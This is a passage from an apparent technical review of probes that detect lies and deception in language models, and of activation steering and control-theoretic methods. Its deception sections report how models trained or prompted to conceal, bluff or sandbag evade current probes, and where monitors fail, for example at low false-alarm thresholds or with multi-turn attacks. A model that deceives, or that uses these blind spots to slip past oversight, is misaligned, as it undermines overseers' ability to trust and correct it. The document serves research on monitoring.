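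A classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The fault was in the probe, and better training data fixed it. The 550 negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann added made up only about 3% of their training data, which may be why they helped so little.

Later tests found other limits to these probes. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's did poorly on sentences written by a language model. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), text irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed the probes' outputs. In the same experiments, moving a premise's representation along a probe's direction changed where the representation of a conclusion drawn from it fell on that direction, which is some evidence that models use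 these directions.

A reliable probe may measure something other than the property it is named after. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) finds that truth probes predict when a model will take back a wrong answer, and suggests that they measure the model's awareness of error more than factual truth. This would be an advantage in a lie detector, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

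### Detecting strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and then inserted the same factual statement as its reply. They trained a logistic regression probe on the activations during the reply to predict which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement ended truthfully.

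Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that these probes reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. This is impressive transfer for probes trained on statements about topics such as whales. However, they sometimes flagged completely honest replies and often flagged fiction and role-play.

In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers told a model either to lie or to be honest, then inserted replies that didn't state an answer, so the model could not have lied. Probes still separated the two instructions. A probe trained on pairs of these instructions can therefore get a high AUC by detecting the instruction, whether or not a lie follows.

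A probe with a high AUC can also make a poor alarm. The AUC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one at which false alarms are rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe with an AUC of 0.979 for detecting falsified reports by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of the agents' deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

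Small errors in setting the threshold can matter just as much. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false positives. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across replies, but the probe classified each reply by its average score. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on the role-playing test to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1% of harmless replies.

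If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 replies would include 100 deceptive ones. A probe with the corrected figures would flag about 73 of them, along with about 1,000 honest replies, so only 7% of its alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a closer look, but not if an alarm is treated as proof of deception.

### One universal probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better choice of training prompts could produce a universal detector. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the tokens the probe read. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a much larger Llama model, the instructions explained 71.0%.

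They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the lie. The figures fit that explanation, but the share of variance a factor explains also depends on how much the researchers varied it. The instructions covered many kinds of behaviour, while the replies were always short factual statements.

They then wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard honest-or-deceptive prompt gave a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

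The larger gain is an upper bound, because they chose the best probes after seeing the results, and the best of many probes scores well partly by luck. Two tests suggest that luck doesn't explain the whole gain. The probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial data for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the top three in only eight.

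The standard probe did worst on a dataset in which models face pressure to lie about facts they know. Its AUC there was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged its truthful answer about a software fault as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive if the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies judged the answer correctly. The best probe for this dataset was trained on instructions about lying under pressure and had an AUC of 0.697.

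Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A developer who saw only those scores would think the problem was solved.

### The right space, the wrong direction

When a probe fails on new data, the information may have disappeared from the activations, or the probe may be reading the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, separated these possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 on a dataset in which a model confirms or denies its insider trading when questioned, but only 0.706 on reports about the trades and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

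They then described the activations using the 100 main directions of variation in the role-playing data. Probes trained directly on the new datasets in this space reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the information was still there and could be extracted with a linear probe.

Next, they used labelled examples from each new dataset to select a few of the 100 directions, but still trained the probe's weights on the role-playing data. With 8 to 15 directions, the resulting probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the new data. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did not transfer well, and seemed to capture surface features of the role-playing scenarios.

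A monitor for unforeseen deception would not have labelled examples to guide this selection. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each direction from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate how well the contrast would generalize. Keeping the 19 top-rated directions raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap with label-based selection. On deliberate underperformance, the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed only 25% of the gap. Yoo and Skapars used one small model and one training dataset, and did not test whether the model uses the selected directions.

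### Models trained to lie

Most tests prompt a model to lie, but developers worry more about a model that learns to deceive during training. Cooney and colleagues compared the two cases. They first ran four detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, which ranged from two billion to a trillion parameters. One detector was a probe of the 2025 kind. Another read the model's activations as it answered yes or no to the question "did you lie?" All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

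They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models referred to the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. The figures below are medians for the same underlying models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
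| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The 2025-style probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, but at its preset threshold it did barely better than guessing. It also failed when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so it could not detect this kind of lie even in a model that had not been fine-tuned to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's decline.

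A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. The comparison favours this language model, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might contribute to a wider audit.

### A bad probe or several concepts

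A probe that fails on new lies may have learned the wrong direction, or there may be no single direction for deception. Training on more kinds of deception may not show which explanation is right. Suppose honest replies lie at (0, 0), bluffing moves the activations to (1, 0) and concealment moves them to (0, 1). A probe trained only on bluffing gives concealment the same score as honesty. A probe trained on both can add the two coordinates and detect either one perfectly, even though bluffing and concealment have no change in the activations in common.

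A better test is to train a probe on every kind of deception but one, then compare its accuracy on the omitted kind with that of a probe trained only on that kind. If deception has a common direction, the general probe's accuracy should approach the specialized probe's as the training set covers more kinds. If the general probe stays near chance while the specialized probe does well, the omitted kind has its own representation. Researchers could also erase the direction for bluffing and check whether a newly trained probe can still detect concealment, and whether the model still conceals things.

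The test data has to differ from the training data in more than topic. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the probe may have detected that template rather than lying.

Existing results suggest several overlapping directions. The scores of Natarajan and colleagues' 16 specialized probes fell into four groups. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated strongly with one another, while the probe for counterfeiting was in a group by itself. Yoo and Skapars needed a different selection of directions for each new dataset, and only five directions appeared in more than one selection. When Cooney and colleagues trained the 2025-style probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. None of these experiments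 used the full leave-one-out design.

Deception also includes more than false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss this deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a model could also deceive by taking on the role of someone who doesn't know the answer, even though none of its personas ever lies.

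Bad labels can produce results that look like either problem. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset in which models supposedly lied by giving wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. For 34% of the supposed lies, their automated check disagreed with the answer marked as correct. If the check was right, many of those replies were not lies, and a perfect lie detector would have looked unreliable.

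When a probe fails after the model is trained further, *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends testing both the original probe, with its direction frozen, and a newly fitted one. If only the new probe works, the model still contains the information, but the old direction no longer captures it. A below-chance score from the old probe is therefore not evidence that the model has lost information about what is true.

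### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little to the cost of a request. Having a second language model read everything could double the cost.

The simplest probe scored each token linearly and averaged the scores. It missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts, because averaging dilutes the signal from the harmful tokens. If 200 harmful tokens each score +10 and the other 999,800 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is −0.998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

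Taking the highest score instead avoids the dilution but creates false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the threshold by chance, the probe flags about 1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and nearly all of those with 900,000. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues take weighted averages of the scores over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
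| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average, linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest single-token scores | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The last three probes are not linear, because a small neural network transforms each activation first. But the second probe also has such a network and still missed most long attacks, so changing how the probe combined scores did the most to fix that problem.

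Kramár and colleagues trained their final probe only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The training data also included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about past security incidents. They tested the probes on several kinds of data not used in training and concluded that probes need both a better design and varied training data to generalize broadly.

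The best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain 8%, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and these methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

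Data for Google's task was easier to label than data for detecting deception. Security experts can read a request and usually agree on whether it asks for an attack, so developers can collect reliable examples of each new kind of data and measure the probe's errors. To label a lie, developers would also have to know what the model believes.

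## Does pushing activations along a direction have a predictable effect?

Pushing a model's activations along a direction usually changes its average behaviour as intended, within a limited range of strengths. The effect on a single input is much harder to predict, and for some behaviours the push has the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Methods that measure the result of each push and correct it can work even with a poor linear model of the network, but they control only the quantities they measure.

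### The linear prediction

Researchers usually compute a steering vector v in the same way as a persona vector, by subtracting a layer's average activations on examples without a behaviour from its average on examples with it. While the model generates text, they add a multiple of v to the activations h:

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength.

Let m(h) be some measure of the behaviour. Its first-order expansion is

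m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α·(v·∇m(h))

Under the linear approximation, doubling the push doubles the effect. The effect can still differ between inputs, because the gradient ∇m depends on h. Using one fixed vector and strength for every input also assumes that v·∇m hardly varies between them.

Both predictions can fail even in a model that is linear up to its last step. Suppose the behaviour has probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and a push of size α adds α to the score s. At a probability of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so the linear prediction for a push of 4 is 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is impossible for a probability; the true value is 0.98. The same push raises a probability of 0.02 to about 0.5, but raises a probability of 0.98 by less than 0.02.

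For this reason, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) measured the difference between the scores of two possible answers instead of a probability. This removes the saturation caused by converting scores to probabilities, but not any nonlinearity in the layers between the push and the output.

### What happens as the push gets stronger

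Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that in a simplified language model the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α grows. They then steered eleven real models towards concepts such as joy and evil. The share of responses showing the concept, as rated by a judge model, mostly followed such a curve. But most individual words related to the concept became more likely at first and then less likely, as a few others came to dominate.

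They also derived the cost. Suppose steering adds α·M(z) to the score of each possible next word z. If the model had already learned the right probabilities, its average prediction error (cross-entropy) rises by about

½·α²·Var(M)

where the variance is over the words the model might produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α because the error was already at its minimum, where the slope is zero. A linear approximation would therefore predict that steering does no damage at all, whereas doubling a small push roughly quadruples the damage. In the real models, the error on a million tokens of web text did rise from its minimum in a U shape.

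At high strengths, the error levelled off because transformers normalize their activations. Once the added vector αv is much longer than the original activation h, the normalized sum is nearly the same whatever h was, so the output hardly depends on the prompt.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored whole answers for personality traits and found that trait expression peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Trait scores probably declined because a judge can't recognize a trait in incoherent text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found this problem in a more recent model, Qwen3.6-27B. Stronger fixed pushes towards honesty and compassion raised cross-entropy more, but two methods with more controlled shifts avoided this further rise.

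A push strength that works at one layer may be wrong at another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studied a two-billion-parameter model whose activations were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22. The researchers scaled their pushes to the length of the activations, and at layer 24 the pushes made the text incoherent.

The right strength also depends on whether the model is used for ordinary chat or as an agent with tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six models in both settings and measured the strength needed for half of the full effect. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B needed 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B seemed to need about 21% more. Comparing the two settings at a single strength can therefore mislead. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times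 at another.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as willingness to accept correction. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and applied each steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a straight line to the score difference against strength and called its slope steerability.

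Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely within every dataset and was negative for some inputs. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the inputs. An average can hide this. If half of the inputs have a steerability of +3 and the other half have −1, the average is +1.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled "A", others when it was "B", and similarly for "Yes" and "No". This happened even though the researchers had balanced these labels in the data they used to make the vectors. The labels explained much of the variation for some datasets, but left most of it unexplained for others.

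They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors made without these instructions still worked reasonably well in many cases, but usually less well than when no instructions were added. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instruction. This is inconvenient because people steer a model mainly to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

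### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

Braun used 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model to look for signs in the activations that a steering vector would be unreliable. Each pair of examples gives a difference between activations with and without the behaviour, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Vectors were more reliable when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the average, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector, relative to their spread.

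Disagreement among the pairs could produce backward steering. For example, if half of the pairs differ by (3, 0) and half by (−1, 0), the average difference is (1, 0), which is opposite to the direction for the second half.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved 3% to 50% of inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended, depending on the dataset. The experiments used 250 training examples and 500 test examples per dataset. In the least steerable datasets, the activation differences for some examples were at right angles to the steering vector.

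Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple to approximate representations that are often nonlinear. The measurements are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Tan and colleagues point out that an unsteerable dataset may be too small or badly made, or may mix several behaviours that the model treats as separate, each of which could have its own good direction. Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful vector need not be the only direction that controls a behaviour.

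Directional agreement is a useful screen because a developer can check it before steering anything. It can show that one vector summarizes the examples poorly, but not whether a curve or several vectors would summarize them better.

### Steering along a curve

When a representation is curved, adding a fixed vector can also move some points backwards. For example, if the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday forward one day. Adding the same vector to Friday moves it back almost a day, to a point about 10 degrees from Thursday.

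*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), on image generators, gives a formula that avoids this. The method first learns a curve γ and a function e(h) that estimates an activation's position along it. It then applies the push

γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h))

On the circle, this would move each day forward by the same angle. If γ is a straight line with direction w, the push is αw for every input, which is ordinary steering.

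Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, steer along a different kind of curve. They map activations into coordinates that include products of the original ones, find the main directions of variation there, and add a straight push in these new coordinates. After they map the result back, the size and direction of the push depend on the starting activation. They also add back any part of the activation that the new coordinates didn't capture.

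On artificial data spread over spheres in 512 dimensions, this method and linear steering did about equally well when the spheres were nearly flat. As curvature increased, linear steering pushed points far off the spheres' surface. Results on two small language models were more mixed. The first four rows show the rise in the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour, in percentage points. The other rows show the rise in a judge's score out of 100.

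| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
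| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |

On the Llama model, the curved method and linear steering each won four of the eight comparisons, although Raval and colleagues describe the curved method as consistently better. On Phi, linear steering barely moved any of the multiple-choice behaviours. Either curvature or a badly tuned linear baseline could explain this. The table also leaves out how much steering damaged the text, so a larger shift doesn't necessarily mean better control.

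### Activation-LQR

The best evidence for linear methods comes from *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, ICML 2026). The paper treats a language model's layers as successive time steps. The state is the activation vector z at the last token, and the action is a steering vector u added after each layer. The paper applies the linear quadratic regulator, which engineers use to balance robots.

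The first step is to choose a reference path through the layers. They use the average activations on desirable prompts, such as harmless ones, and compute each layer's Jacobian A there. If δz is the deviation from the path, the linear model is

δz_next ≈ A·δz + u

The controller minimizes a total cost that penalizes both deviations, through a matrix Q, and pushes, through a matrix R. The Riccati recursion finds the best response by working backwards from the last layer. It keeps a matrix S, which gives the lowest possible future cost of a deviation. At each layer it calculates

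K = (S_next + R)⁻¹·S_next·A

S = Aᵀ·[S_next − S_next·(S_next + R)⁻¹·S_next]·A + Q

where K is the gain, which converts a deviation into a push.

Suppose there is one dimension, all costs equal 1, and each layer passes errors on unchanged. The recursion then gives a gain of 0.5 at the last step, 0.6 at the one before and 0.615 before that. Earlier errors need a stronger correction because they would otherwise incur a cost at every later layer. If each layer instead halves errors, the gain is 0.25 at the last step and 0.26 at the one before. A fixed steering vector does not account for what later layers will do to an error.

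In use, the controller measures how strongly the feature is present at each layer by projecting z onto a unit-length direction v, the normalized difference of means. If the target is β*, the push is

u = (β* − v·z)·K·v

The push is proportional to how far an input falls short of the target, so an input that already meets the target gets no push. Researchers can calculate the gains once and reuse them for every prompt if the Jacobians don't change much between prompts.

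### How far the linear model holds

Skifstad and colleagues tested that condition by computing 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B on different prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between them reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, at only about 0.5 even for prompts about the same concept. Many steering methods act on the middle layers. Tan and colleagues, for example, found that steering worked best at layer 13 of their 32-layer Llama model.

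Two layers can also score high while responding to different inputs, because the score compares the directions in which a layer's output changes most, but not the input changes that cause them. Suppose one layer copies its first input to its first output and ignores its second input, while another copies its second input to its first output and ignores its first input. Their score is a perfect 1. The score also ignores a Jacobian's overall size.

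The error bound gives a more direct account of the linear model's limits. Let Φ_(k,i) be the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k − 1. The deviation at layer k is then at most

‖Φ_(k,1)‖·‖δz₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φ_(k,i+1)‖·(‖εᵢ‖ + ½·Lᵢ·‖δzᵢ‖²)

where the sum runs over the layers before k. The term εᵢ arises because an average of many paths is not generally a path that the network would follow itself. The quadratic term is the Taylor remainder, with Lᵢ measuring how quickly the Jacobian changes.

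In one dimension, suppose that A − K is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is zero. A deviation e then becomes at most 0.5e + 0.5e² at the next layer. If the deviation starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.375 and then 0.26 over the next two layers. If it starts at 2, the bound grows to 3 and then 6. The controller is therefore guaranteed to shrink a deviation toward zero only if it starts below 1.

The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constants L from sampled paths, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for every prompt. In addition, the theorem applies to a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, whereas the one they used corrects only the measured feature. In a harder test with a Japanese prompt and a reference path from prompts about code, the bound became much looser, but tracking stayed stable.

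### Large effects and their costs

For the main test, they had each model continue 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text ranging from harmless to highly toxic, and repeated this five times. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. Arrows show the change from the original model to the steered one.

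| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 54.5% → 53.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 8.96 → 22.35 | 66.5% → 65.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 66.0% → 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 79.4% → 78.5% |

These reductions are large, but some methods that use less compute came close. In Gemma-2-2B, adding fixed difference-of-means vectors cut toxic outputs to 0.50% with a perplexity of 8.70, slightly lower than the unsteered model's.

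Steering towards truthful answers had different side effects. In Qwen-2.5-14B, it raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 53.2 to 76.3 but lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 78.8% to 71.7%. Another steering method, ODESteer, reached a combined score of 71.6 and kept general-knowledge accuracy at 78.1%. In Llama-3-8B, activation-LQR raised the combined score from 46.2 to 63.6 without reducing general-knowledge accuracy.

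The losses show that the push affects more than the targeted behaviour, but not that the network is nonlinear outside the targeted direction. The measured feature may overlap with others, and the gain matrix K can turn the push away from v. Either effect would disturb unrelated features even in a perfectly linear network. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, next-word scores are exactly linear in the push, yet steering still makes predictions worse.

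Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording how other feature readings change as the target rises. Changes in proportion to the push would suggest that the directions overlap, while accelerating changes would suggest curvature. The published results cover the behaviour but not these other readings, so local linearity remains much better supported for the targeted feature than for the rest of the model.

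Even the targeted behaviour doesn't respond in proportion to the target. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and churches at once, doubling the target raised the share of stories about football from 14% to 61%, and doubling it again raised the share only to 88%.

### Why feedback can work with a poor model

Suppose we want to raise a feature reading by 1. Our linear model predicts that a push of 1 will do this, but the real network responds only 60% as strongly, leaving an error of 0.4. If we keep measuring the result and pushing by the remaining error, the error falls to 0.16, then 0.064, then about 0.026 after four pushes. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − g, where g is the real response divided by the predicted one. The error shrinks for any g between 0 and 2, so repeated correction works even if the model greatly overestimates the response, as long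 as it has the sign right. If the sign is wrong, each correction increases the error, by 20% when g is −0.2.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe ordinary steering as proportional control, in which the push is a fixed multiple (the gain) of the current error. Under a constant disturbance, this leaves a lasting error. If each layer adds 1 to the error and the controller removes half of it, the error settles at 2. Raising the gain reduces the lasting error, but too high a gain causes oscillation. Their alternative, PID steering, adds an integral term, which accumulates past errors until it cancels the disturbance, and a derivative term, which limits overshoot. In their tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proportional control settled at a nonzero error, while PID steering settled near zero.

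However, Nguyen and colleagues calculate these errors from averages over training prompts. The pushes therefore don't respond to what happens on a new prompt, so Skifstad and colleagues regard the method as effectively open-loop. They built another PID controller that measures the feature during generation but uses no Jacobians. Comparison with this controller shows how much the linear model adds beyond feedback alone. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B on especially toxic prompts. The share of distinct word pairs is a rough check for repetitive text.

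| Target strength | Toxic outputs, PID | Distinct word pairs, PID | Toxic outputs, activation-LQR | Distinct word pairs, activation-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 43.7% | 66% | 43.7% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 17.7% | 64% | 19.6% | 55% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 60% | 13.4% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 40% | 6.9% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 13% | 2.8% | 53% |

At low strengths, PID, the controller without a linear model, removed more toxicity than activation-LQR and kept the text more varied. At the highest strength, text generated with PID became incoherent, while activation-LQR still worked. In the main test, both reduced this model's toxic outputs to 0.04%, but perplexity was 191.95 with PID and 11.88 with activation-LQR. In Qwen-2.5-32B, however, the two had almost the same toxicity and perplexity.

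The same target can produce pushes of different sizes, so it is fairer to compare the methods at similar toxicity. In Llama-3.2-1B, activation-LQR at a strength of 2.5 left 0.8% of outputs toxic with 48% distinct word pairs, better than PID's 1.0% and 40%. In Gemma-2-2B, PID did better on both measures, with 0.4% and 58% against activation-LQR's 1.0% and 56%. The linear model seems to help most when a strong push would otherwise break a fragile language model.

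Feedback corrects only the quantity that the controller measures. Both of these controllers measure a projection of the activations, not toxicity itself. If the projection stops tracking toxicity on a new kind of prompt, the controller can reach its target exactly and still fail to control toxicity, for the same reasons that a probe can fail. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an alternative for robots that adjusts the pushes using a physical quantity such as height. Researchers can rarely measure honesty or harm in language models so directly.

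Recomputing the Jacobians for each prompt would show whether a more accurate linear model improves the results of activation-LQR. Replacing them with Jacobians from unrelated prompts would show how inaccurate the linear model can be before performance drops. If neither change matters much, feedback accounts for most of activation-LQR's success, and that success is weaker evidence that language models are locally linear.

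## Do linear control models describe agents that act and learn?

Linear control models describe an agent well while it keeps a familiar system close to a fixed target. They leave out much else that agents do, such as experimenting, switching strategies and changing goals. Linear policies have matched neural networks at simulated running, but the tests required less skill than the scores suggest. For agents built on language models, control theory has so far provided useful concepts but few tested predictions.

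### The optimal linear controller

In the LQR problem, an agent sees the state x of its environment and chooses an action u. The state then changes according to

x_next = A·x + B·u + noise

and the agent pays a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at every step, with Q and R pricing deviations and effort as in activation-LQR. If the agent knows A and B and the task never ends, the best action is u = −Kx. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the gain as

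K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹·BᵀMA

where M, the value at which the Riccati recursion settles, solves

M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB·(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹·BᵀMA

Without noise, xᵀMx is the total future cost of starting from x.

In the one-dimensional system x_next = 1.2x + u, deviations grow by 20% per step if the agent does nothing. With a cost of 0.56x² + u², the equations give M = 1.4 and K = 0.7, so the controller halves the deviation at every step. Random disturbances with variance σ² add 1.4σ² to the expected future cost at each step. The agent's action doesn't affect this amount, so noise raises the expected cost without changing the best action.

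### Acting on an estimate

Suppose the agent sees only a noisy measurement of x, and all the noise is Gaussian. The optimal agent then has two parts. The first is an estimator, the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state as 1.2x̂ + u, where x̂ is its current estimate, and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. The second is a controller, which applies the old gain to the estimate as if it were the true state, u = −0.7x̂. This is called certainty equivalence. Engineers can design the two parts separately, a result known as the separation principle.

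The separation works because the agent's actions cannot change how uncertain it is. The agent knows what it did and can account for the effect of its actions exactly. If the disturbances have variance 0.56 and the measurement errors have variance 1, the variance of the estimation error settles at 0.58 whatever actions the agent takes. The expected value of x² is x̂² plus this variance, so the choice of action depends only on x̂.

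### Learning, thresholds and strategy

An agent of this kind never acts in order to learn, which is optimal if it knows A and B but not otherwise. Suppose x_next = x + b·u, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability because someone may have wired the control backwards. An agent that replaces b with its average, zero, expects no action to change x, so it does nothing and never learns the sign of b. Starting from x = 10, a push of 0.1 would reveal the sign, and the next push could bring x to zero.

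Most reinforcement learning lets an agent restart in a simulator any number of times. Recht contrasts this with adaptive control, in which the agent has to learn during a single run. In 2018, he judged that researchers had not settled on the best approach to adaptive control, even for LQR.

Thresholds also break LQR's linear rule, under which doubling the deviation doubles the best action. If correcting a deviation x carries a fixed penalty of 4 and leaving it carries a penalty of x², the agent should ignore every deviation smaller than 2. Uncertainty matters near a threshold too. Even with the same best estimate of the car's position, a driver beside a cliff should keep further from the edge in fog than on a clear day, but the linear controller would steer identically in both.

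A fixed gain cannot represent a choice between strategies either. A car heading straight for a tree can pass it on either side, but a rule that steers in proportion to the car's distance from the centre line produces no steering when the car is on that line.

### Is there a model or an optimizer inside?

Contributors to AI alignment forums have debated whether such a controller contains a model of its environment and whether it counts as an optimizer. With perfect observation, the LQR controller multiplies a measurement by 0.7 and makes no predictions. The designer needed a model to calculate this gain, but the controller runs without one. The same gain is also optimal for a different system, x_next = x + u, with a cost of 1.63x² + u², so someone who knew only the gain could not recover the dynamics or the goal. With noisy observation, however, the estimator does contain an explicit model,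 because it computes 1.2x̂ + u at every step.

A controller optimized in advance and one that optimizes as it runs respond differently when the environment changes. If the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the old gain multiplies deviations by 1.1 per step and the system diverges. An agent that noticed the change and solved the problem again would choose a gain of about 1.35 and shrink deviations by more than half per step. Receding horizon control works somewhat like this agent. It plans a short way ahead with a model, takes one step, observes the result and plans again. Recht describes a controller of this kind that kept a simulated humanoid upright even with a poor model.

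### Finding the gain by trial and error

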